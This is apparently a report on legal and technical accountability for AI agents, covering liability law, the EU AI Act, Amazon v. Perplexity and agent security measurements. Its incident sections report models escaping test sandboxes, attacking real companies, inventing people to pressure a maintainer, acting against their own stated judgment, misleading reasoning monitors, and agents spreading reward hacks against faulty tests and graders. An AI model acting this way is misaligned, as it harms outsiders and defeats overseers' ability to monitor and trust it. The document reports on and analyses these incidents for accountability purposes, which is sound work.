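The traveler can't escape the contract just because no person reviewed the sale. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows software on both sides to form a binding contract. It also lets individuals undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's software, if that software had no way for them to correct the error. This rule works well for someone who types 11 tickets instead of one, but it less clearly covers a bad choice by the buyer's own software.

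Under agency law, a principal is bound by acts they authorized and by acts an outsider reasonably believed they had authorized because of something the principal said or did. The airline received a token with permission to book and no price limit, so it can argue that it relied on the token. The traveler would then have to recover the money from the travel assistant's deployer, whose software dropped the $400 limit. If the token had included the limit and the airline had ignored it, the traveler would have a much better claim against the airline.

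However, a legal "agent" is a person or company. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Taken literally, this means the traveler bought the seat directly, using a tool. That could leave the traveler worse off than if a human travel agent had bought it, since people can sometimes disown a purchase that their agent had no authority to make.

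A software vendor can be its customers' legal agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US federal judge in 2024 allowed a claim to proceed that a vendor of AI software for screening job applicants had acted as the employers' agent. Under this theory, a rejected applicant can sue the vendor without having a contract with it.

A negligence claim depends on what a careful company would have done. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that a deployer need only have been able to foresee the kind of harm, even if nobody could have predicted the agent's exact mistake, and that published incidents have put deployers on notice that agents exceed their instructions. It extends the argument to directors, who may be expected to know that employees use agents without approval. In the flight case, a price check would have cost almost nothing, so leaving it out is hard to excuse. But many courts restrict negligence claims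 for purely financial losses, so the traveler would probably do better with a contract claim.

California is testing how far a developer's duties go in a lawsuit it filed against OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents and models. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about its safety. The court has not yet decided whether these allegations are true.

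### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Claimants must prove a defect but not carelessness. A manufacturer remains liable for defects in updates under its control, and a company that substantially modifies a product can become liable as its manufacturer. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after release.

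The directive also helps claimants who cannot see inside the software:

1. The claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court must also protect trade secrets.
3. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
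4. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided the claimant shows they are likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

A manufacturer can only disclose records that exist, and the directive imposes no general duty to keep logs. But it lets courts presume a defect when a product violates mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm in question. Its preamble gives the example of a product that lacks legally required logging.

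The directive compensates individuals for death, injury, damaged property and the loss of data they don't use professionally, but not for purely financial losses. A traveler whose agent deleted their family photos might have a claim under it, while one whose agent bought the wrong ticket would have to seek a refund under national contract and negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

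### Logs, oversight and incident reports under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (2024/1689) sets duties that apply before anyone is harmed. The strictest duties cover *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An ordinary flight-booking agent is not listed as high-risk. The act uses "provider" for roughly what this field calls a developer.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
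|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Design it so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and report serious incidents |
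| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days, or sooner in the gravest cases |

Article 73 sets shorter deadlines of ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

Most high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the act, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it covers only high-risk systems, so in practice it has little to apply to until the rules defining those systems take effect.

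Article 12 describes what logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system, but for most systems it doesn't specify which fields they must contain. A company could therefore keep a lawful log that doesn't let an auditor establish who approved an action. The article also doesn't require one company's log to connect to another's. Article 14 assumes that a person can follow what the system does, but Anthropic's experiment with human approval gives reason to doubt this. A company could therefore give someone a stop button without having anyone who would notice when to press it.

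### Rules in the United States, Singapore and China

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in their defense that the AI caused it autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that someone else was partly at fault, so the law does not make them automatically liable. In the flight case, none of the three companies could use the autonomy defense, but the traveler would still have to show which of them was at fault.

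Another California law, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. At the federal level, Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would regulate agents directly, and the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would create a federal product liability claim for AI systems. Neither has become law.

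Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, recommends that organizations limit an agent's risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable for it, use technical controls, and help users act responsibly. The framework is voluntary, but a claimant might use it as evidence of what a careful deployer would have done. Otsuka and colleagues list guidance from Singapore's cybersecurity agency that treats identity spoofing as a threat to agents and suggests authentication controls.

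China's rules cover parts of the problem. Otsuka and colleagues list measures on labeling AI-generated content, a revised Cybersecurity Law, and draft rules on "virtual humans" that would prohibit bypassing authentication. The revised law's AI provisions took effect on January 1, 2026, and Kurtz and Krawiecka report that the same amendments expanded its reach abroad. A foreign company whose agents deal with people in China may therefore have to comply with the law.

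In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues concluded that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents. This is right if they meant a dedicated framework, but ordinary contract and negligence law still apply. A Canadian tribunal, for example, held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot misinformed a customer about fares.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

A US lawsuit has tested whether a user's permission is enough to let an agent use a website whose operator objects. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with a built-in agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon through the user's account.

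Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not authorized to use the Amazon store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, the complaint alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released an update to evade it. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

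Amazon had a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the ruling lets a website revoke a company's access even if users willingly gave the company their passwords. On March 9, 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. About a week later, the Ninth Circuit paused the order.

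On August 4, the Ninth Circuit threw the order out. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show, among other things, that Perplexity itself had intentionally accessed Amazon's computers. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes how the Assistant works:

1. The user asks the Assistant to find an item.
2. The browser on the user's computer requests the page from Amazon and displays it.
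3. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
4. The servers send back instructions, and the Assistant carries them out in the browser.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) and four other organizations had argued in a brief that Perplexity's servers never directly access Amazon's. The judges found this consistent with both companies' descriptions. They concluded that the user accesses Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool. The claim under California law failed for the same reason. The court was also concerned that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability, as McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*.

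The result depends heavily on where the software runs. If a travel assistant runs on its maker's servers, the maker's own computers connect to the airline's, and *Power Ventures* might be the closer precedent. The judges limited their decision to the facts before them and wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the area of law that includes negligence, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

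A user's permission was enough to defeat the hacking claims at this stage, but it does not override a website's terms. The court did not decide whether an agent must identify itself. The transparency rule in Article 50 of the EU AI Act concerns telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, so an agent that deals only with a shop's software probably has no duty under that rule to identify itself.

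Amazon asked for a rehearing on August 18. According to MLex (2026), Amazon argued that website owners are best placed to guard against rogue agents and should be able to set the terms for agents entering their sites. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on September 10.

Amazon then shifted toward contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21, accusing Perplexity of making a statement to the Ninth Circuit that was inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. If Amazon can prove that the court misunderstood how Comet reaches Amazon's store, it could weaken the basis of the August ruling.

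Amazon had also just begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. It told customers in a popup that access by an unauthorized agent violated conditions they had agreed to. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Constantin reports that Meta had already said Muse can't see passwords and uses them from secure storage.

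Relying on terms of service can expose users to legal risk, because they agreed to the terms. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's customers. He worries that people could take on serious legal risk by failing to check every website's conditions, but also sees why the law might respect a site's clear refusal. The August ruling makes the user responsible for the access, although Perplexity decided whether its agent would identify itself. Goldman suggests that courts may look more closely at how much a software provider does for its users, and at some point treat the provider as the one acting.

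### Who bears a disputed purchase

For a traveler who paid by credit card, US law limits liability for unauthorized use to $50. A purchase is unauthorized if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder gained nothing from it. This covers some agent purchases much better than others:

| What happened | Likely result for the cardholder |
|---|---|
| A thief steals the agent's payment credential and buys a seat for a stranger | Unauthorized, so the cardholder owes at most $50 |
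| The agent spends $1,900 despite a $400 limit | Unclear, and may depend on whether the seller could see the limit |
| The agent buys a $395 flight that arrives after the meeting | Authorized, so the cardholder probably bears the loss |

Debit cards are riskier because the money has already left the account. Under the US Regulation E, a payment generally doesn't count as unauthorized if the customer gave the card or other means of access to the person who made it, unless the customer has told the bank that the person no longer has permission. This makes sense for a card lent to a relative, but it is unclear how the rule applies to card details given to an agent, because software is not a person, although the company running it is.

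EU payment law puts more of the burden on banks. If a customer denies authorizing a payment, the bank has to prove that it authenticated the payment. A record that someone used the card is not necessarily enough to prove consent, so a bank that can show only a valid agent credential may still have to refund the customer.

A signed payment mandate would be useful evidence in either system. If the traveler's mandate set a maximum of $400, a $1,900 charge would contradict it. If it set no maximum, the signature would help the airline. When the cardholder wins, the bank and the seller still have to settle who bears the loss, usually under the card network's rules.

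If the card dispute fails, the traveler can still claim against the assistant's deployer. The traveler was willing to spend $400 and would have a usable seat, so the claim would probably be for at most $1,500. Few people would go to court over that amount, especially if they first had to get records from three companies.

### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Under *strict liability*, a deployer would pay for harm its agent caused even if the deployer had taken every reasonable precaution. The traveler would not have to identify the missing safeguard. Deployers would also have a reason to look for safeguards that courts do not yet require. In 2020, the European Parliament proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, with compulsory insurance and a cap of €2 million for death or injury. The Commission did not adopt this approach in its later proposal on AI liability.

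One objection to strict liability is that it can make the wrong company pay. A small travel agency might configure its agent carefully but be held liable for a fault in a model it could not inspect. It could try to recover the money from the developer, but the developer's terms may rule this out. *Law at the Speed of AI* adds that if companies have no practical way to manage and insure the risk, strict liability could discourage them from using agents at all. That might be desirable for agents that control medical equipment, but it would be an excessive way to reduce ticketing errors.

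Compulsory insurance would ensure money is available for claims even if the deployer goes bankrupt. Insurers could also charge careful deployers less. Suppose an assistant makes a million bookings a year and one in 2,000 goes wrong, at an average cost of $1,500. The expected loss is 500 × $1,500 = $750,000 a year, or 75 cents per booking, which a deployer could easily add to its prices.

Agents are difficult to insure because their mistakes are not independent. If a faulty model update spoiled one in five of the next 100,000 bookings, the loss would be 20,000 × $1,500 = $30 million, or 40 years of normal claims. Every other deployer using that model might file claims in the same week. Insurers have been cautious even without such an event, and since January 2026 US insurers have had standard clauses they can use to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. A legal requirement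 to buy insurance could therefore fail if nobody offered affordable cover. Governments could cap each insurer's losses and pay the rest, but taxpayers would then bear part of the deployers' risk.

### Safe harbors for good records

A *safe harbor* protects companies from some or all liability if they meet set conditions. For agents, the conditions could include keeping tamper-evident logs, identifying the principal and reporting incidents quickly. Companies would then have less reason to avoid creating evidence that someone could use against them. Texas's AI law already includes a limited version, a defense for companies that discover a violation through an internal review and substantially follow NIST's AI risk framework or a similar one.

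One objection to a full safe harbor is that good records do not make an agent safe. The agency could document perfectly how its agent bought a $1,900 seat, and the traveler would still have to pay for it. Lawmakers would also have to define good records, and companies would have little reason to do more than the law required as agents changed.

A rule narrower than a full safe harbor seems better and would keep most of the benefit. Companies with complete records could avoid punitive damages and regulatory fines but would still have to compensate the victim. When a company fails to produce a record it should have kept, courts could also presume that the record would have hurt its case, much as they do under the EU directive when a manufacturer withholds evidence. The presumption must allow for accidental losses, such as those from a server fire.

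### Legal personality for agents

The law could also make the agent itself a legal person that can own assets, sign contracts and be sued, as companies can. *How to Count AIs* argues that the law will need this option. It would be most useful when nobody can find the principal, or when an agent has run for so long under so many owners that no single person's instructions explain what it did. A harmed traveler could then sue the agent and collect from its account without first working out who was responsible for it.

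In 2017, the European Parliament similarly asked the Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons". More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year, arguing in part that the proposal was based on an exaggerated view of what robots could do.

The more practical problem with making an agent a legal person is that its owner could use it to avoid liability. A fraudster could give an agent $500, let it cause $50,000 of damage and lose only the $500. Company law has the same weakness, but people can copy an agent in seconds, and it is unclear whether each copy would be a new legal person or would share the original's debts. Lawmakers could require every agent to have enough assets or insurance to cover the harm it might do, but they could impose the same requirement on the deployer without making the agent a legal person.

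## Current use of these measures and the incidents of 2026

A refund claim or lawsuit over an agent's purchase depends on someone having identified the agent and recorded what it did. Most agent developers publish little about whether they do either.

### What developers disclose about their agents

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of December 31, 2025. They filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, websites and demos, and did not test the agents' behavior. They found no public information for 135 of the index's 240 safety fields.

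Most of the agents don't disclose by default to users or outsiders that they are AI, so a shop that gets an order from one can't rely on it to identify itself. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that 64% of the safety fields were empty for agents that work through a web browser, compared with 63% for business agents and 43% for chat agents. Browser agents also act with the least supervision, and they do so on other companies' websites. But the Index covers only five browser agents, so their figure could change a good deal if one more developer disclosed its safety information.

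Only four of the 13 agents with the most autonomy had published safety evaluations of the agent itself. The AI Agent Index website lists these as ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Customers of the other nine might find tests of the underlying model, but these don't cover the tools and permissions that the developer added. Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI agents* (2026) reports that 23 of the 30 agents had no information on third-party testing.

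A field can be empty even if the safeguard exists, because a company may keep excellent logs and describe them only to paying customers. Staufer and colleagues gave every developer four weeks to correct its entry, but only four developers sent substantive comments. The Index is also almost a year old, and some developers have published much more since then, including Anthropic's tests of auto mode. Still, an airline that gets a request from an unfamiliar agent usually has only public information to judge it by.

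### Surveys and a measurement of live servers

Surveys are an unreliable guide to what companies do, partly because many sponsors sell identity or security software. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from mid-2025 in which 62% of 1,993 respondents said their organizations were at least experimenting with agents, but they warn that such reports are prone to hype and conflicts of interest. The figure cited earlier for shared API keys has a further weakness, because respondents can report only the keys they know about, and they may not know about one that an engineer pasted into a script last year.

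Measuring live systems avoids this problem. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, used search engines for internet-connected machines to look for servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. They contacted each candidate to confirm what it was and ended up with 7,973 live servers:

| What a caller needs | Servers | Share |
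|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| A static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| An OAuth login | 2,428 | 30.45% |

The operators of about seven in ten servers could therefore learn at most which key the caller had. Most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one gave anyone who connected access to more than 5,000 internal customer records. The company had meant the server for internal use and had forgotten to add authentication.

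Servers that used OAuth also had security flaws. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of them and found at least one flaw in each, some serious enough to let an attacker take over a user's account. These 119 were probably less secure than average, because strict company controls kept the researchers from testing another 316. Search engines also miss servers inside private networks. The protocol has specified OAuth for remote connections since March 2025, so operators seem to be slow to adopt the standard and implement it correctly.

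### Agents that entered real systems

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to a Washington Post article listed in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI's staff did not notice for weeks. The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records.

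Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, and its September follow-up adds a fourth. In each, a Claude model was doing a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

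- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four runs it recognized that the company was real, and it kept going. It copied data and deleted records.
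- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, had deliberately left internet access on for its test. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it.

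Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's case involved three companies. The problem is therefore not limited to one laboratory or one contractor's mistake.

The questions that a full system of accountability should answer turn out quite differently for the two best-documented sets of cases:

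| Question | Anthropic's four cases | AISI's July test |
|---|---|---|
| Could those affected tell what was acting, and for whom? | The two organizations that Anthropic first reached had noticed nothing | The maintainer distrusted the code, but false identities hid its source |
| Which records existed? | Transcripts of the models' reasoning and actions | Transcripts, plus alerts from network monitoring |
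| Who noticed, and when? | Anthropic, up to three months later for the first three cases and seven months later for the fourth | AISI's security team, about three days after the conduct began |
| What stopped it? | The research model stopped itself, and the repository's security system removed the package | The maintainer refused the code, and AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert |
| Who was told? | Irregular, the affected organizations, the evaluator METR and the public | GitHub, the users involved, other affected parties, METR and the public |
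| Did anyone bear a consequence? | An EU request under the AI Act, but no reported penalty | None that AISI reported |

### Good records that nobody was reading

Anthropic's records were good enough to reconstruct a break-in from seven months earlier. After finding the fourth case, the company searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known cases again and no others as severe.

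The same records did not help the affected companies during the attacks. Each run lasted 10 to 34 hours, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to raise an alarm. AISI's case ended sooner because its network monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. But AISI acknowledges that this was general security monitoring, and that a monitor built to follow the test could have caught the conduct earlier.

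Anthropic also held all the useful evidence. An affected company's own logs contained nothing that pointed to Anthropic, so the company might never have learned who had entered its systems if Anthropic had not told it. Anthropic began its review on July 23 and notified the three organizations on July 27. That was fast, but the decision to notify them was Anthropic's, and the voluntary US practices would also leave that decision to the developer.

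Voluntary credentials for agents would probably not have helped the victims much. Mythos 5 opened its account at the software repository with a disposable email address, and in AISI's test it posed as several people. Ordinary caution worked better. The repository scanned its packages, the maintainer read the code before accepting it, and a member of the public who was suspicious of a file opened it in an isolated environment. AISI nevertheless describes the margin between failure and success as narrow in several cases.

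### What the models said about their actions

In its July report, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the model, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model usually attacked anyway, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the conduct to biased reasoning and recklessness, and says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from what the model wrote.

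The correction affects who is responsible. Most of the fault would lie with whoever set up the test if the model had been reasonably misled, but more of it lies with the developer that trained the model if the model was disregarding the evidence. The distinction made little difference to Anthropic, which was both the developer and a party to the faulty setup, but it could determine who pays in a dispute between a travel agency and its model supplier.

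AISI's researchers compared a model's words with its actions more directly. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the July case in a simulation. They edited the summary of the model's earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked about the situation, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked in every sample when the researchers let it resume the task. Adding a section with an instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 samples.

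Six of the seven models in the comparison frequently attacked in situations where they had said an attack would do harm, though for three of them this mismatch between answers and actions was clear only with some wordings of the question. Opus 5.5 did not attack, but it more often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test, so this result may not carry over to real work.

These results are a problem for any safeguard that relies on questioning the agent. Hardt's AAuth, for example, lets the traveler question the agent before approving a request, but a sensible answer about the $400 limit would not show that the agent would respect it.

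Biased reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They caught the other cases but would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that no real harm was occurring. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action, caught the conduct reliably, and the auto mode classifier would have blocked two of the three main cases. Anthropic ran these tests on incidents it already knew about, so the results are weaker evidence of how well these tools would catch new ones.

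### Few consequences so far

In *EU's first AI Act case marks a threshold for AI agents*, Linford (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first enforcement requests under the act to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. Such requests can lead to penalties. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is still undecided. Anthropic's July report describes helping the affected organizations repair the damage but doesn't mention compensation. Organizations that want to claim compensation know whom to sue only because Anthropic contacted them.

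### How far the incidents can be generalized

The incidents show that current agents can harm outsiders for months without anyone noticing, but they are much weaker evidence of how often this happens. In Anthropic's first search, six of 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's test, agents exceeded the scope in about one run in 12, and *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. The rates differ so much partly because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and because a faulty prompt in some of its runs suggested that the task had no solution within its limits.

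These rates don't apply to an agent that books flights, because the tested models had instructions to attack something and the testers had turned off safeguards that ship with public models. Anthropic found that the safeguards on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked the three main cases. But Anthropic also offers Mythos 5, without Fable 5's safety classifiers, to invited organizations that work on cyber defense, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

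Almost all the public evidence also comes from the organizations whose agents caused the incidents. They deserve credit for publishing it, and Anthropic gave METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. But Anthropic's first search missed a case, and its larger one relied on Claude to read the flagged transcripts, even though Claude could share the blind spots of the models it was checking. AISI has searched about 40,000 of its own past transcripts. A company that never searches could report no cases because it doesn't know about the ones in its files.

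### Cheating that spreads between agents

In AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. Behavior that spreads between agents in this way is a particular risk for companies that use one agent to check another.

*Reward hacking* means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the check. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied it in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty, so correct code would fail it. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code or reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code just to satisfy the test, which the instructions prohibited.

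In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Agents in teams could read a shared file of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labeled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents without these labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

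The experiment with an AI reviewer matters most for companies that use agents as checkers. The reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats, an excellent result by the usual measure. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Nearly every cheat was labeled "rejected", but its code still showed the agents how to pass the test.

Behavior varied a great deal between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but many of the main experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. The results are strong evidence that cheating can spread in this way, but the percentages do not reliably predict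 how often a travel agency's agents would cheat.

A DeepMind study suggests that cheating can arise among AI agents without researchers introducing it. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes 100 agents that worked on 71 open mathematical problems and shared a library of results. They had solved 37 correctly when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes, fraudulent proofs had been accepted for the remaining 34. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* explains that the platform added every accepted proof to the library automatically, so agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones. Only a minority of the agents cheated, but they spoiled almost half the results.

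A checker should therefore mark rejected work and also remove it from the agents' shared files. The company still needs a copy as evidence, so it should keep one in audit records that the working agents can't read. If a bad result has already been accepted, correcting the label helps only partly. In one of Vaid's experiments, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

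Restarting the agents may work better. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. Early warnings also helped. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning from an honest agent, and two after a second warning. But once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

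The checker should also be a different model from the agents it checks. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that when one copy of a model starts to misbehave, other copies in the same situation are likely to do the same, and recommends a monitor from a different model family if possible. There are few families to choose from, because nearly all the agents in the AI Agent Index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini. A travel agency whose sales agent runs on one of these could use another to check the agent's bookings, but the airline's agent may well run on the same model as the checker.

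## How the parts fit together, and what existing proposals leave out

Most parts of an accountability system depend on another part. A log entry can be attributed to an agent only if that agent has authenticated itself, and a monitor can recognize an excessive price only if someone recorded the limit. A second model that checks an agent's bookings can raise an alarm, but the alarm leads to a stop only if someone can revoke a credential the agent needs. If all the travel agency's agents share one key, the agency can't stop one without stopping them all. A court can order a refund only if the traveler has evidence and a company to sue.

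### From the request to the refund

Suppose the three companies in the flight case have every part, and the only fault is that the travel assistant dropped the $400 limit when it passed on the task. The case would then go like this:

1. At 2:50 p.m. the traveler asks for a cheap flight, $400 at most. The assistant's software records the instruction.
2. At 2:52 the assistant proves its identity to the agency and delegates the task. The permission covers searching and booking until 3:30, with no price limit.
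3. At 3:01 the agency's agent orders a $1,900 business-class seat. The airline checks the signature and the permission, finds both in order and issues the ticket. No monitor raises an alarm, because the companies that know the price don't know the limit.
4. At 3:05 the agency sends the airline the latest hash of its log, so it can no longer rewrite these entries unnoticed.
5. That evening the traveler sees the charge, withdraws the assistant's permission and asks for a refund.
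6. The companies produce their records of the trip. A reviewer checks the hashes and signatures, then follows the links from the ticket back to the instruction.

The airline sold a seat under a valid permission, so it has a good defense. The traveler's instruction included the limit, but the delegation two minutes later did not, and only the assistant's software handled the instruction in between. This puts the assistant's deployer at fault, and the identity link gives the traveler the deployer's legal name. The traveler would probably keep the seat and recover up to $1,500.

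The agency's responsibility depends on the message the assistant sent with the task. If the assistant asked only for a flight next Friday, the agency's agent did nothing clearly wrong. If the assistant asked for a cheap flight, a $1,900 seat is hard to defend, and the assistant's deployer could try to recover part of the refund from the agency. The two companies can resolve that dispute after the traveler receives the refund.

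### Removing one part at a time

| Part removed | What goes wrong in the flight case |
|---|---|
| Authentication | Anyone could have sent the order, so the agency can deny that it came from its agent |
| Link to a responsible party | The records point to "travel-assistant", but the traveler can't find out which company runs it |
| Delegation | The agents use the traveler's password, and the airline's log shows the traveler buying the seat |
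| Records | The traveler has only a receipt, and each company blames another |
| Monitoring | The assistant's deployer learns of the fault from complaints, after many more bookings |
| Technical enforcement | The traveler can't withdraw the permission, and the assistant may book again |
| Legal consequences | Everyone agrees that the assistant's deployer was at fault, and it declines to pay |

The traveler could still get a refund without monitoring or revocation, though other travelers might lose money in the meantime. Without records or a link to a company, the traveler would have no one to claim from, even if the monitor were excellent. The priorities reverse when money can't repair the harm. If the assistant were about to send the traveler's passport number to a stranger, blocking the message would help far more than keeping a perfect record of it.

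Some parts also need much wider adoption than others. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that agent identifiers are useful only if other parties recognize them, whereas tools for reviewing or undoing an agent's actions help even if few companies use them. The agency could install a gateway this week without asking anyone, but it can't make the airline keep records that link to the agency's.

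A company can have every part of an accountability protocol and still find that the parts don't work together. Reid and colleagues describe a purchasing agent that negotiates for server hardware over several days. Its company mistakenly authorizes $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during the negotiation. The agent checks its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The permission system had the correct limit, but nothing prompted the agent to check it again. Reid and colleagues recommend checking the agent's authority again just before it commits, and adding a cooling-off period in which a person can still cancel.

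### Proposals that list what is needed

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, was an early attempt to treat several parts together. It assesses agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs, and for each it outlines designs that differ in how much they reveal and how intrusively they collect data. Unlike a watermark on text or images, an identifier also covers what an agent does through tools and outside services.

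A year later Chan and seven coauthors expanded the list to nine parts in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. One of the additions is an *agent channel*, a separate entrance for agents to a digital service. If malicious instructions start spreading from agent to agent, an airline could close this entrance and keep selling to people. The paper suggests attracting agents with faster service and higher request limits. It warns that this may be urgent, because agents that can easily use the ordinary website will have less reason to switch. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would require large platforms to provide something similar.

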